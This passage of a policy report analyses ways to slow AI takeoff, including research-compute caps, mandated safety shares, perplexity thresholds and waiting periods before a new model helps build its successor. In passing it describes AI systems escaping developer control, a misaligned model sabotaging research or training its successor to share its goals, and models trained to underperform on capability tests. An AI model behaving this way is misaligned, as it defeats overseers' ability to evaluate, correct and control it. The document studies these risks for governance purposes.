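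The safety share raises a harder problem, since most research helps with both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. The proposed answer is to make companies publish the code and results from their safety computing. A company that slips in capabilities research then pays for all of it, while its competitors share the benefit. The drawback is that companies won't use their production code in experiments they must publish, which makes the safety work less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at 5%, allowing some exceptions, and raising it to 25% once the arrangement seems to work.

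These shares would deeply cut the computing power for capabilities research. According to one estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from 2025, inference took 44% of OpenAI's computing power, leaving 56% for training and experiments. The minimums would leave 5% for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would also advance capabilities about as much as another 5% would, which makes the effective share 10%. A drop from 56% to 10% is a reduction by a factor of between five and six.

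Because these minimums are shares of a company's total computing power, the amount left for capabilities research would grow with the total. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the company would be back to its old amount of research compute in about a year and a half, though still far below where it would otherwise have been. Every extra chip for capabilities research would require fourteen more serving customers and five more doing safety work. That might slow research further, or it might encourage companies to build data centres faster.

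Calero prefers to set the amount of research compute directly, in three layers. A hard cap would limit each company's total for the year. Below the cap, a tax would start at a level of use high enough to spare small companies, then rise more and more steeply. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one giant model, and would be a backup safeguard if the company disguised other research.

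Combining a cap with a tax is meant to address harms that grow in different ways. Some may arrive suddenly once models pass a certain level, such as a catastrophic attack with AI help or a system that escapes its developers' control. A cap suits these because it fixes the quantity of computing power, so nobody has to guess what price would keep companies below that limit. Other harms grow gradually, as society fails to keep up with change. A tax suits these because the most valuable research can continue and the cost to the industry is easier to predict. The tax also becomes less restrictive over time, since companies will pay more for computing power as AI gets more useful. That relieves pressure, but it also means the tax will gradually stop slowing research unless the rate keeps rising.

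Another weakness of a tax is that the companies most willing to pay it may be those whose research is speeding itself up the most, which are the ones a government would most want to slow. For a related reason, Calero rejects tradable permits like those governments use for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whichever company emits it, but a calculation is riskier at a frontier developer than at a start-up.

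### What a tenfold cut would do

With a tenth of the research compute, a takeoff would take about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8), according to simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In both scenarios compared, the company stops adding chips at the start, and in one it also loses nine-tenths of its research compute. The slowdown would be larger relative to a company that kept adding chips.

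The modification matters because other takeoff models handle sudden cuts badly. They measure capability by multiplying all the computing power ever spent on training by the efficiency of today's software. Cutting that accumulated total by ten makes existing models worse overnight, though the company still has them. Leaving the total alone has the opposite fault, since each new algorithm then improves training that finished years ago and the cut seems to do little. The modified model adds up capability as training happens:

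dE/dt = T · S

- E is effective training compute, the model's measure of capability.
- T is how much training the company does per year.
- S is the efficiency of its software.

After a tenfold cut, T drops to a tenth and capability at first grows at a tenth of its old rate. Growth then recovers somewhat, because software goes on improving. At any given level of capability, it settles at a rate N times slower than without the cut. If r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

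N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

The cut slows a company in two ways. The company can run fewer experiments, so its software improves more slowly. It also does less training, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to find. The table shows N for some illustrative values.

| Fall in research effort (r) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
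| 3.2-fold | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The top row uses the guess of the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*. Even with that guess, the takeoff takes 3 to 5.5 times as long, because the cut reduces the company's training as well as its experiments. The labour-only equation in the previous section used a different method and gave a slowdown of 3 to 8 times for the same cut. It therefore seems fairly safe to expect the takeoff to take several times as long, provided the cap covers all three uses of research compute.

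The estimate of six depends on experiments being the main bottleneck during a takeoff, with AI labour adding little. The figure for how strongly research effort responds to experiments came from a poll of AI researchers, and the formula assumes that this response stays the same across a tenfold change, which nobody has tested. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The simulations cut experiments, agents and training in equal proportion, while a real company would protect whatever mattered most to it and lose somewhat less time. On the other hand, the simulations treat all training as one continuous run. Real developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which would set them back much more on a small computing budget.

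The timing of the cut changes the figure only a little. The median drops to about five if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The formula gives a takeoff about four times slower for the 70% and 25% minimums, if the company's total computing power stays the same.

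### What slower growth would do

A milder policy would let research compute keep growing, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while computing power also grew at a steady rate.

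Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve according to the equation from the previous section, with experiments in place of researchers. After enough time,

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Here γ measures how much the time horizon responds to training compute. The estimate is 0.454, so doubling the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 37% longer. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon.

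To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. However, two families are a small sample, and the line levelled off slightly among the biggest models.

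In the model, if computing power grows as OpenAI itself projects, with growth slowing from about 2028, AI can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the slight levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. The slowdown in this scenario comes from limits on money and construction rather than a cap, but a policy that produced the same growth in compute would have the same effect in the model.

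These results depend on leaving labour out of the model. It assumes that more or better researchers achieve nothing without more experiments, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. Adding human researchers changes the results only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers makes a larger difference. If AI labour grows as fast as compute used to, and keeps growing at that rate when compute slows down, then with the same parameters, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by only about a third.

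METR found that growth in computing power didn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is some evidence against strict proportionality. The estimate is a better guide to the years before AI did much of the research than to a takeoff.

In the model, a one-time cut in compute slows progress only temporarily, and a lasting slowdown also requires compute to grow more slowly. If a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute and then expands what remains at the old rate, its progress eventually returns to the old rate but stays a fixed time behind. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the lag is just under two years, which is how long compute takes to grow tenfold.

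### Limiting computing power or limiting capability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would rather limit the models themselves. He wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. If careful work can make the risk very small, it makes sense to stop the careless projects and let the others continue. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because AI will bring great benefits.

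OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with developers passing each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wants developers to share these thresholds partly for commercial reasons. It says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards. It also wants rules that allow for different technical approaches, which a limit on capability does more easily than a limit on a single input such as computing power.

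OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.76 reduces that to 2.1.

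That difference is small for the gain in capability it appears to bring. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce a flood of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore thinks developers should agree on a limit and not cross it until they have, for instance, a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

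Thresholds like these have an advantage over compute caps because they include the effect of better algorithms. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration. A company that finds a dramatically better algorithm might well cross a perplexity threshold while staying under its compute cap.

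It might also avoid the line, because perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. The same commentary points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in that period. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI admits this gap and several others:

- Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.
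- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near it, tiny improvements could mean large jumps in intelligence, so thresholds would have to sit closer and closer together.

Others in the industry have also objected. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different developers' scores aren't directly comparable. The proposal sets no first limit or date. It also doesn't define the safety milestone or specify who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

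The AI Futures Project favours caps on research compute for now. Its post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* argues against making progress depend on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. Lifland cites the post in his disagreement with Amodei and says contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. The group's emphasis has changed since August, when it called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, if governments had time to prepare it and ran it well.

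The case for the risk ceiling in August was that speed is only a proxy for danger. A company that chooses a safer algorithm needing ten times the computing power gains nothing under a compute cap, but under a risk ceiling it gains more room to continue. A company that catches its model trying to influence its successor's goals should withdraw that model rather than rely on the clumsier remedy of slowing down.

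A limit on risk requires someone to estimate that risk. The AI Futures Project considered limiting each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover to 1% a month. With three companies over eighteen months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42%. If the assessors were slightly too relaxed and the true monthly figure was 2%, the total would be about 66%. Assessors would have no past takeovers to learn from, and the companies would press them to give favourable estimates. A government could also use flexible judgements to punish a company it disliked. Computing power is easier to measure, and the same limit would apply to every company, so cheating and favouritism would be easier to spot.

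A company could also game capability tests by training a model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch this by training the model on AI research tasks and seeing whether its hidden ability emerged.

The argument about instruments stems from a disagreement about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. Amodei seems to think good choices can do it much sooner, though *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes him for asserting this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, a compute cap needlessly delays projects that are already safe, but if Lifland is right, a threshold will let developers proceed too early, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether a developer has met it.

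The two kinds of limit can work together, and probably should. A threshold doesn't slow a company until the company reaches it, and during a takeoff that could happen before anyone had finished testing the company's previous model. A cap on research compute would give testers more time. Calero links the two limits by offering a larger research compute allowance to companies whose safety cases are approved, which gives them a commercial reason to do safety research. Safety cases would still be hard to judge, but a mistaken approval would raise a company's compute cap instead of removing it.

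### Would the delay last?

The main objection to all of these limits is that overhang could cause a burst of progress when a cap ends. Calero thinks a temporary cap could be worse than useless if the burst comes in what he calls a critical window, when models are close enough to dangerous capabilities for safety work to achieve the most.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which concerns caps on training compute, says that such a burst can happen only if the cap ends suddenly or developers get around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. If progress simply resumes at its old rate after a pause, everything is delayed by the length of the pause and there is no burst. AI Impacts expects developers to catch up partially.

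Suppose a tenfold cut in computing power lasts two years and reduces research effort 3.2-fold. If the chip supply doesn't grow in the meantime, the growth models suggest that the company would make as much software progress in those two years as it would otherwise have made in about seven and a half months. When it gets its old chips back, it would still be about 16 months behind, a delay two-thirds as long as the cut.

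Suppose the supply of chips keeps growing and the company can use all of them the day the cap ends. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithms then converge on the level they would have reached without a cap, and half the remaining gap closes within months. This happens because the company still has easy ideas left to find and far more computing power to find them with. On this account, a temporary cap that ends abruptly causes very little permanent delay.

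Real companies would probably catch up more slowly than that. AI Impacts points out that developers learn from each training run, so a huge run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size the year before. A capped company would also get less of the revenue, investment and talented staff that AI brings in, all of which feed later progress. The overhang might also grow more slowly. If capped companies want fewer chips, chip makers will earn less and improve their products more slowly. Calero expects this to matter for a cap of around five years but not for a six-month pause. The effect would be weak under the AI Futures minimums, because the same companies would be buying chips to serve customers. They might be able to move those chips back to research very quickly when the rule ended.

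A cap that rises gradually avoids the abrupt end and adds time when it is most useful. A six-month pause before a critical window only delays the window by six months, while halving the speed of progress during a six-month window gives people a year to work in. Calero would start such a slowdown before the window and continue it until safety work stopped producing much. The slowdown is meant to allow some capability growth, because researchers learn more about dangerous systems from models that resemble them.

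How fast the cap can rise depends on what it limits. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, and cite an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together, these produce a roughly sixteenfold gain each year. Halving that pace on a logarithmic scale means allowing only a fourfold gain, and better algorithms alone provide nearly that much. A cap on the compute used in a single training run could therefore rise by only about 13% a year if it left algorithmic progress untouched. A cap on research compute would also slow algorithmic progress, so in Whitfill and colleagues' model it could let compute double each year and still halve the pace.

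Another reply to the overhang objection is to leave the cap in place. AI Impacts says that if a policy is stable and nobody can evade it, it makes no difference how fast developers could go without it. But those conditions get harder to meet over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that only the largest companies could train today will need a twenty-seventh as much computing power in three years, not counting any improvement in chips. More people can then reach the forbidden level, and anyone who breaks the rule gains more. A government would have to widen its enforcement each year or let the ceiling rise. A change of government, a court ruling or a scare about a foreign rival could also end the policy suddenly. The AI Futures Project expects a purely American slowdown to last about a year at most, because it estimates China would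 catch up in about that time.

A cap might also push companies to find algorithms that need fewer chips, which would offset part of its effect. AI Impacts doubts that a cap on training runs would lead to much extra progress of this kind, because that would mean companies had been passing up algorithmic gains they could already have made. A cap on research compute leaves even less room for such progress, because companies need compute to test more efficient algorithms.

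The closest real test of a cap comes from Chinese developers, who have been short of chips for years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or adopting methods that others had already shown to work. Following therefore cuts their lag by about half, but a capped leader would have no one to follow. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies differ from American ones in more than chips. Still, the estimate that they would be only about a year behind without following, despite having far less computing power, suggests that a modest cap may not slow AI research much.

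A cap may fall hardest on the companies that a government would least like to hold back. If the leader uses ten units of research compute and its nearest rival uses three, a ceiling of three units for everyone removes the leader's advantage without slowing the rival. If the leader is also the more careful company, it loses time it might have used for precautions, and more companies end up at the frontier together. Calero accepts that his company-level cap would do this, and that the whole field might need a limit because ideas spread between companies. A company could also split itself in two to get two allowances.

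Minimum shares avoid the levelling effect. If every company may use at most 5% of its computing power for capabilities research, the leader keeps its proportional advantage and its rivals slow down too. But those rivals would also get the published safety work, including any capability gains mixed up in it, and a company the rule doesn't cover would get those gains without having to limit its own research.

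## Making developers wait before a new model works on its successor

Under a *waiting period*, a company may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later models until a fixed time after the new model finishes training. Unlike a compute cap, which limits how much research the company can do, this rule limits which models may help with it. The company keeps its chips and staff and can continue the research with its older models.

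Waiting periods are meant to lengthen the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build.

### A minimum generation time

Some of the growth models described earlier reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how hard that is by treating progress as a series of trips round the loop. Each trip adds a finite amount to capability, so capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many trips fit in before it. That requires the trips to get shorter quickly enough. Trips of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than a year. Trips of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on shorten too slowly, and their total length grows without limit.

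A minimum generation time therefore rules out growth to infinity. If each generation takes at least 60 days, at most six fit in a year, and each adds a finite gain, so the total gain in a year is finite. This is true whether or not ideas get harder to find, and whether or not AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, the two unknowns that made the effect of a compute cap hard to predict. The same paper argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for infinity, so it helps that a minimum works without anyone knowing.

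The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a toy case in 1985 in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. Each doubling lets them finish the next one in half the time. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. If they instead had to stop for 60 days after each doubling, they would finish only three doublings in the first four years and reach the tenth after about five and a half. But from then on their speed would double roughly every 60 days, an increase of more than sixtyfold a year.

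A minimum generation time doesn't limit how much each generation adds, either. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 2, and each generation adds the square of the current capability. If each generation takes 60 days, capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million within 240 days. Nobody expects AI to follow that rule, but it shows that growth can be explosive without reaching infinity in a finite time. Progress can also be dangerous without accelerating. The paper points out that research running steadily at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

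### Why the wait matters more as the loop speeds up

A 60-day wait would make a six-month generation a third longer and a one-week generation almost ten times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows development a little while progress is slow and much more once it is fast, without anyone having to adjust the rule.

This arithmetic overstates the delay because it leaves out the research the company can still do with its older models during the wait. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company gets half as much done with the old one, so a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days. If the new model would have made research only a fifth faster, the same wait delays it by 10 days.

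*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a type of equation that can include this effect. In its simplest form,

dA/dt = k · A(t − w)

- A is the capability of the company's best model.
- w is the length of the wait, so A(t − w) is the capability of the best model the company may use for research.
- k is a constant for how quickly a model of a given capability makes progress.

The table compares the two assumptions for a 60-day wait, counting each doubling of capability as one generation.

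| Generation time without a wait | If research stops during the wait | If older models carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| One month | 3 times as long | 2 times as long |
| One week | 9.6 times as long | 4.2 times as long |

The wait still matters most when the loop is fastest, but its effect on a one-week generation falls by more than half. The last column probably understates the delay in one respect, because it assumes that older models can do all the same kinds of research, only more slowly. If the new model could solve problems that the old ones can't, the company would lose more of the waiting time.

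### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period as one of five elements of American AI legislation, in a passage that Lifland quotes. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The company could still use the model for safety research, since the ban covers only that one use.

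Amodei chooses a wait over a simple ban on recursive self-improvement because he thinks a ban would have no obvious boundary. Companies have for years used AI to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to carry out.

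He calls the proposal a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but a wait alone wouldn't prevent it. After the 60 or 90 days, a company could let the model build its successor without human involvement. The rule would slow that process and give people a chance to examine each model before it began work on the next one. A government would need a separate requirement to keep people involved.

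Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. He also said even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

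That is true, but the wait also has to be long enough for people to learn something from it. METR's examination of Anthropic took about ten weeks, so a 90-day wait would leave time for a study of that depth before a new model was used in the research. Fourteen days might be enough for standard tests and an early look at how the model behaves. If Anthropic already spends some of that time testing a new model before its researchers can use it, the experiment adds less than 14 days.

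### How much delay the models predict

The AI Futures Project simulated how much these waits would delay two milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports the median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
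|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are highly uncertain, and some of the assumptions favour the policy. For the longer wait, the simulations assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. A month before that date, Amodei published only an early outline of a law, and it covers only significantly more capable models. For the 14-day wait, the simulations assume that Anthropic's rule continues throughout the takeoff.

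The 14-day wait delays the second milestone by about twice its own length, and the longer waits delay it by a little under twice theirs. So although a company would train many new models on the way, the total delay is about the same as if all research stopped for two waiting periods. This is probably because older models keep working during each wait, and because for much of the period the loop is still too slow for a few weeks to matter much.

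A wait would slow a takeoff much less than a deep compute cap would. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff takes a year and a half from the automation of coding to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If a tenfold cut in research compute made that six times as long, it would add seven and a half years. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than half a year. Lifland thinks that the proposal is a good first step but that the wait should be longer.

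When the rule takes effect may matter as much as how long the wait is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he cautions that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a law that took two years to pass would miss the part of the takeoff when a wait would have the most effect.

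### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

The nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project proposed in August is a much longer wait. The group expects the age limit to allow faster progress than its minimum shares for outside customers and safety research when capabilities are low, and slower progress when they are high.

This is because a compute cap slows every stage of a takeoff by roughly the same factor, while a wait slows progress more as the loop speeds up. On the formula in the previous section, the minimum shares would make a takeoff about four times slower. In the delayed equation above, a nine-month wait slows progress that much only once capability would otherwise double about every five weeks. If capability would otherwise double every six months, the same wait makes progress just 1.8 times slower. A 60-day wait doesn't cause a fourfold slowdown until capability would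 otherwise double about every week.

The nine-month rule puts more of its extra time late in a takeoff, which is when the AI Futures Project most wants it. Mistakes are more dangerous then, but the available AI is also better at helping with safety research and governance. A wait does little, however, if AI is not yet responsible for much of the progress. On METR's central figures for Anthropic, even a complete ban on AI in research would only have cut progress from twice the old rate to about 1.2 times the old rate. A wait would have cut it by less, because developers could still have used slightly older AI.

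Some people who don't expect a rapid takeoff might accept a wait because, if they are right, it will cost the industry very little. A tenfold cut in computing power would be expensive whether they are right or not.

A waiting period should also leave less overhang than a cap does, because the company has been using its chips all along. When the rule ends, the company can put its newest model to work immediately, but it still has to do the research it would otherwise have done months earlier. It would catch up somewhat, because the supply of chips and human knowledge would have kept growing. Most of the delay should last, though it may be short.

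The AI Futures Project sees another advantage in keeping the newest models away from research. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could sabotage the work or train the successor to share its goals. Under the nine-month rule, models capable of this would start work later, after people had had nine months to study them.

Companies would probably also release models to the public before using them for their own research, reversing the present order. The public would then see new capabilities before developers used them to build the next generation. But unlike a compute cap, this rule would let anyone else with access use the released model for AI research while its developer waited, unless it covered them too. An American law wouldn't bind a foreign developer.

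ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. If American developers also delayed the public release of their models, Chinese developers would have less to follow. ChinaTalk suggests that if following American models gives China about six months of progress, an extra six-month release delay might roughly preserve the balance between the two countries. The delay might protect the leader's position, but the public would see new models later.

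### What counts as a new model

Amodei's proposal applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic's experiment to models that advance the frontier. Under both, someone has to decide how large an improvement must be to require a wait. Suppose a rule ignored improvements of less than 5%. A company could then make 15 improvements just below the threshold and end up with a model twice as capable without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait, not the one before it. That would require a reliable measure of capability, which is hard to get given the problems with perplexity and other benchmarks.

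The AI Futures Project's age limit avoids the question because it depends on when a model finished training, not on how much better the model is. But that date can be unclear too. Companies usually train a model in several phases and may keep updating it after they start using it. If small updates don't count, a company could declare a model finished to start the waiting period, then keep improving the model. It might also use a partly trained version for research before the waiting period starts. Anthropic's commitment covers the first 14 days after training, so a law based on its wording would also need to address use before training ends.

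AI systems can also improve without a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists feedback loops that range from decades (new ways of manufacturing chips) to months (better pretraining) to seconds (better scaffolds). A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Under a rule that only delays work by new models, an old model could keep redesigning its own scaffold throughout the waiting period.

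According to the paper, the gains from this loop would probably run out quickly without changes to the model, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Additional training of an existing model is a more serious gap, because it can change the model itself in much less time than a new pretraining run takes. A wait that applied only to newly pretrained models would not slow this faster loop.

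The paper suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. An agency with the power to extend the wait would need this information. If it learned that the time between useful updates had fallen from three months to two weeks, it would know that the loop had sped up and that the rule needed to cover those updates.

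### Safety research during the wait

A waiting period is most useful if people can use the new model for safety research in the meantime. They could test it, look for signs of deception, and find out whether it can help monitor other models. But if a company is allowed to use the model for safety research and not for capabilities research, it has a reason to describe as much of its work as it can as safety research.

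The description would often be partly true. In the Anthropic project described earlier, agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A good method would help people control models more capable than themselves, but might also help a company train those models.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its age limit, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another option is to let the new model do safety research only within the published safety share, but it might then work on code unlike the company's real systems.

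Even an honest company would find it hard to keep safety work separate from capabilities research. Researchers who spend two months watching a new model solve safety problems will pick up ideas from it and carry them back to capabilities research. The company could also have the new model write data for testing an older one, then use that data for training. A rule could ban training on that data, but it could hardly stop researchers from picking up ideas without ending the safety exemption.

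### Who would check

To check a waiting period, auditors have to look at what a model did and decide whether it was AI research, whereas checking a compute cap is mostly counting. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this judgment with some practice. The auditors might use AI to read the records, which would protect trade secrets better than showing them to a person, because a company can shut down the AI and erase its memory afterwards.

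Controlling access may be easier than classifying every task. A company could let only its testing and safety teams use a new model until the wait ended, and auditors could check the permissions and records of use. This wouldn't prove that those teams did only safety work, but auditors would have far fewer people to check. The records would have to cover models that the company never releases. Mowshowitz stresses that the acceleration METR found becomes visible only when unreleased models are included, so a rule that left them out would miss much of the feedback loop.

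Outside auditors may not see enough to check that a developer is observing the waiting period. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the companies haven't fully delivered it. He attributes this partly to intellectual property that even a well-meaning company wants to hide. The records auditors would need are especially sensitive because they would reveal which research ideas a company's best model is pursuing. A law that relies on auditors would first have to settle what they can see.

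### Whether 14 days is worth anything

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's experiment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days. He compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

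Häggström meant his estimate to be generous to Anthropic. It assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that no overhang builds up, and he thinks six generations may be far too many. If older models continued the research and each new model would have doubled its speed, the same six waits would add only 42 days. Based on simulations, the AI Futures Project predicts a delay of about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Häggström used a different endpoint, but both calculations suggest the direct benefit is small.

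Lifland nevertheless calls the delay non-negligible, and thinks a 14-day wait maintained throughout a takeoff would achieve more than the six-week delay Anthropic announced for its next pretraining run. He also sees the experiment as useful practice for this kind of pacing. Anthropic could learn which updates should count as new models, how often researchers ask for exceptions, and whether its records show who used a model for what. If it published the answers, a government could use them to write a rule requiring a longer wait, and other companies would have less reason to call such a rule unworkable.

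This reply is convincing only if the practice leads to a longer wait. Häggström objects that Amodei wants the industry to wait 60 to 90 days but won't do so without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Fourteen days is also a poor test of how much a longer wait would hold a company back. A company can easily go two weeks without its newest model when each generation takes months. Doing without it for three months, while a competitor uses an equally good one, would show much more about whether the company is willing to slow down.

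## Why competitors might refuse to slow down

People in the industry expect a company that slows down alone to fall behind, so few would be surprised that Anthropic is reluctant to adopt a long wait by itself. The objection to throttling is that, because of this expectation, nobody will slow down at all.

Earlier work treated human reluctance as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to far more capable AI unless something got in the way, and he listed disinclination and active prevention among the possible obstacles. The objection is, in effect, that competition removes both.

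### What a company stands to lose

Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI see their rivalry as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if both had held back.

Companies at the frontier of AI hold their leads for only months. If a company that is three months ahead pauses for four while its competitors continue, it will be behind when it resumes, and it may not catch up. Because companies can spend revenue on chips and use better models to help build the next ones, a competitor that gains a small lead early could turn it into a large one.

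Investors also put pressure on companies not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt people with no stake in either company. Researchers who want to work on the best models can also leave a company that slows down and take what they know to one that doesn't.

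A company that takes the danger of AI seriously has another reason to stay ahead, because a more reckless company might otherwise build advanced AI first. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones get there first.

### What a state stands to lose

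Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for a national race to four assumptions:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking, is possible soon.
- Whoever controls it while others don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
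- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing or probably will.

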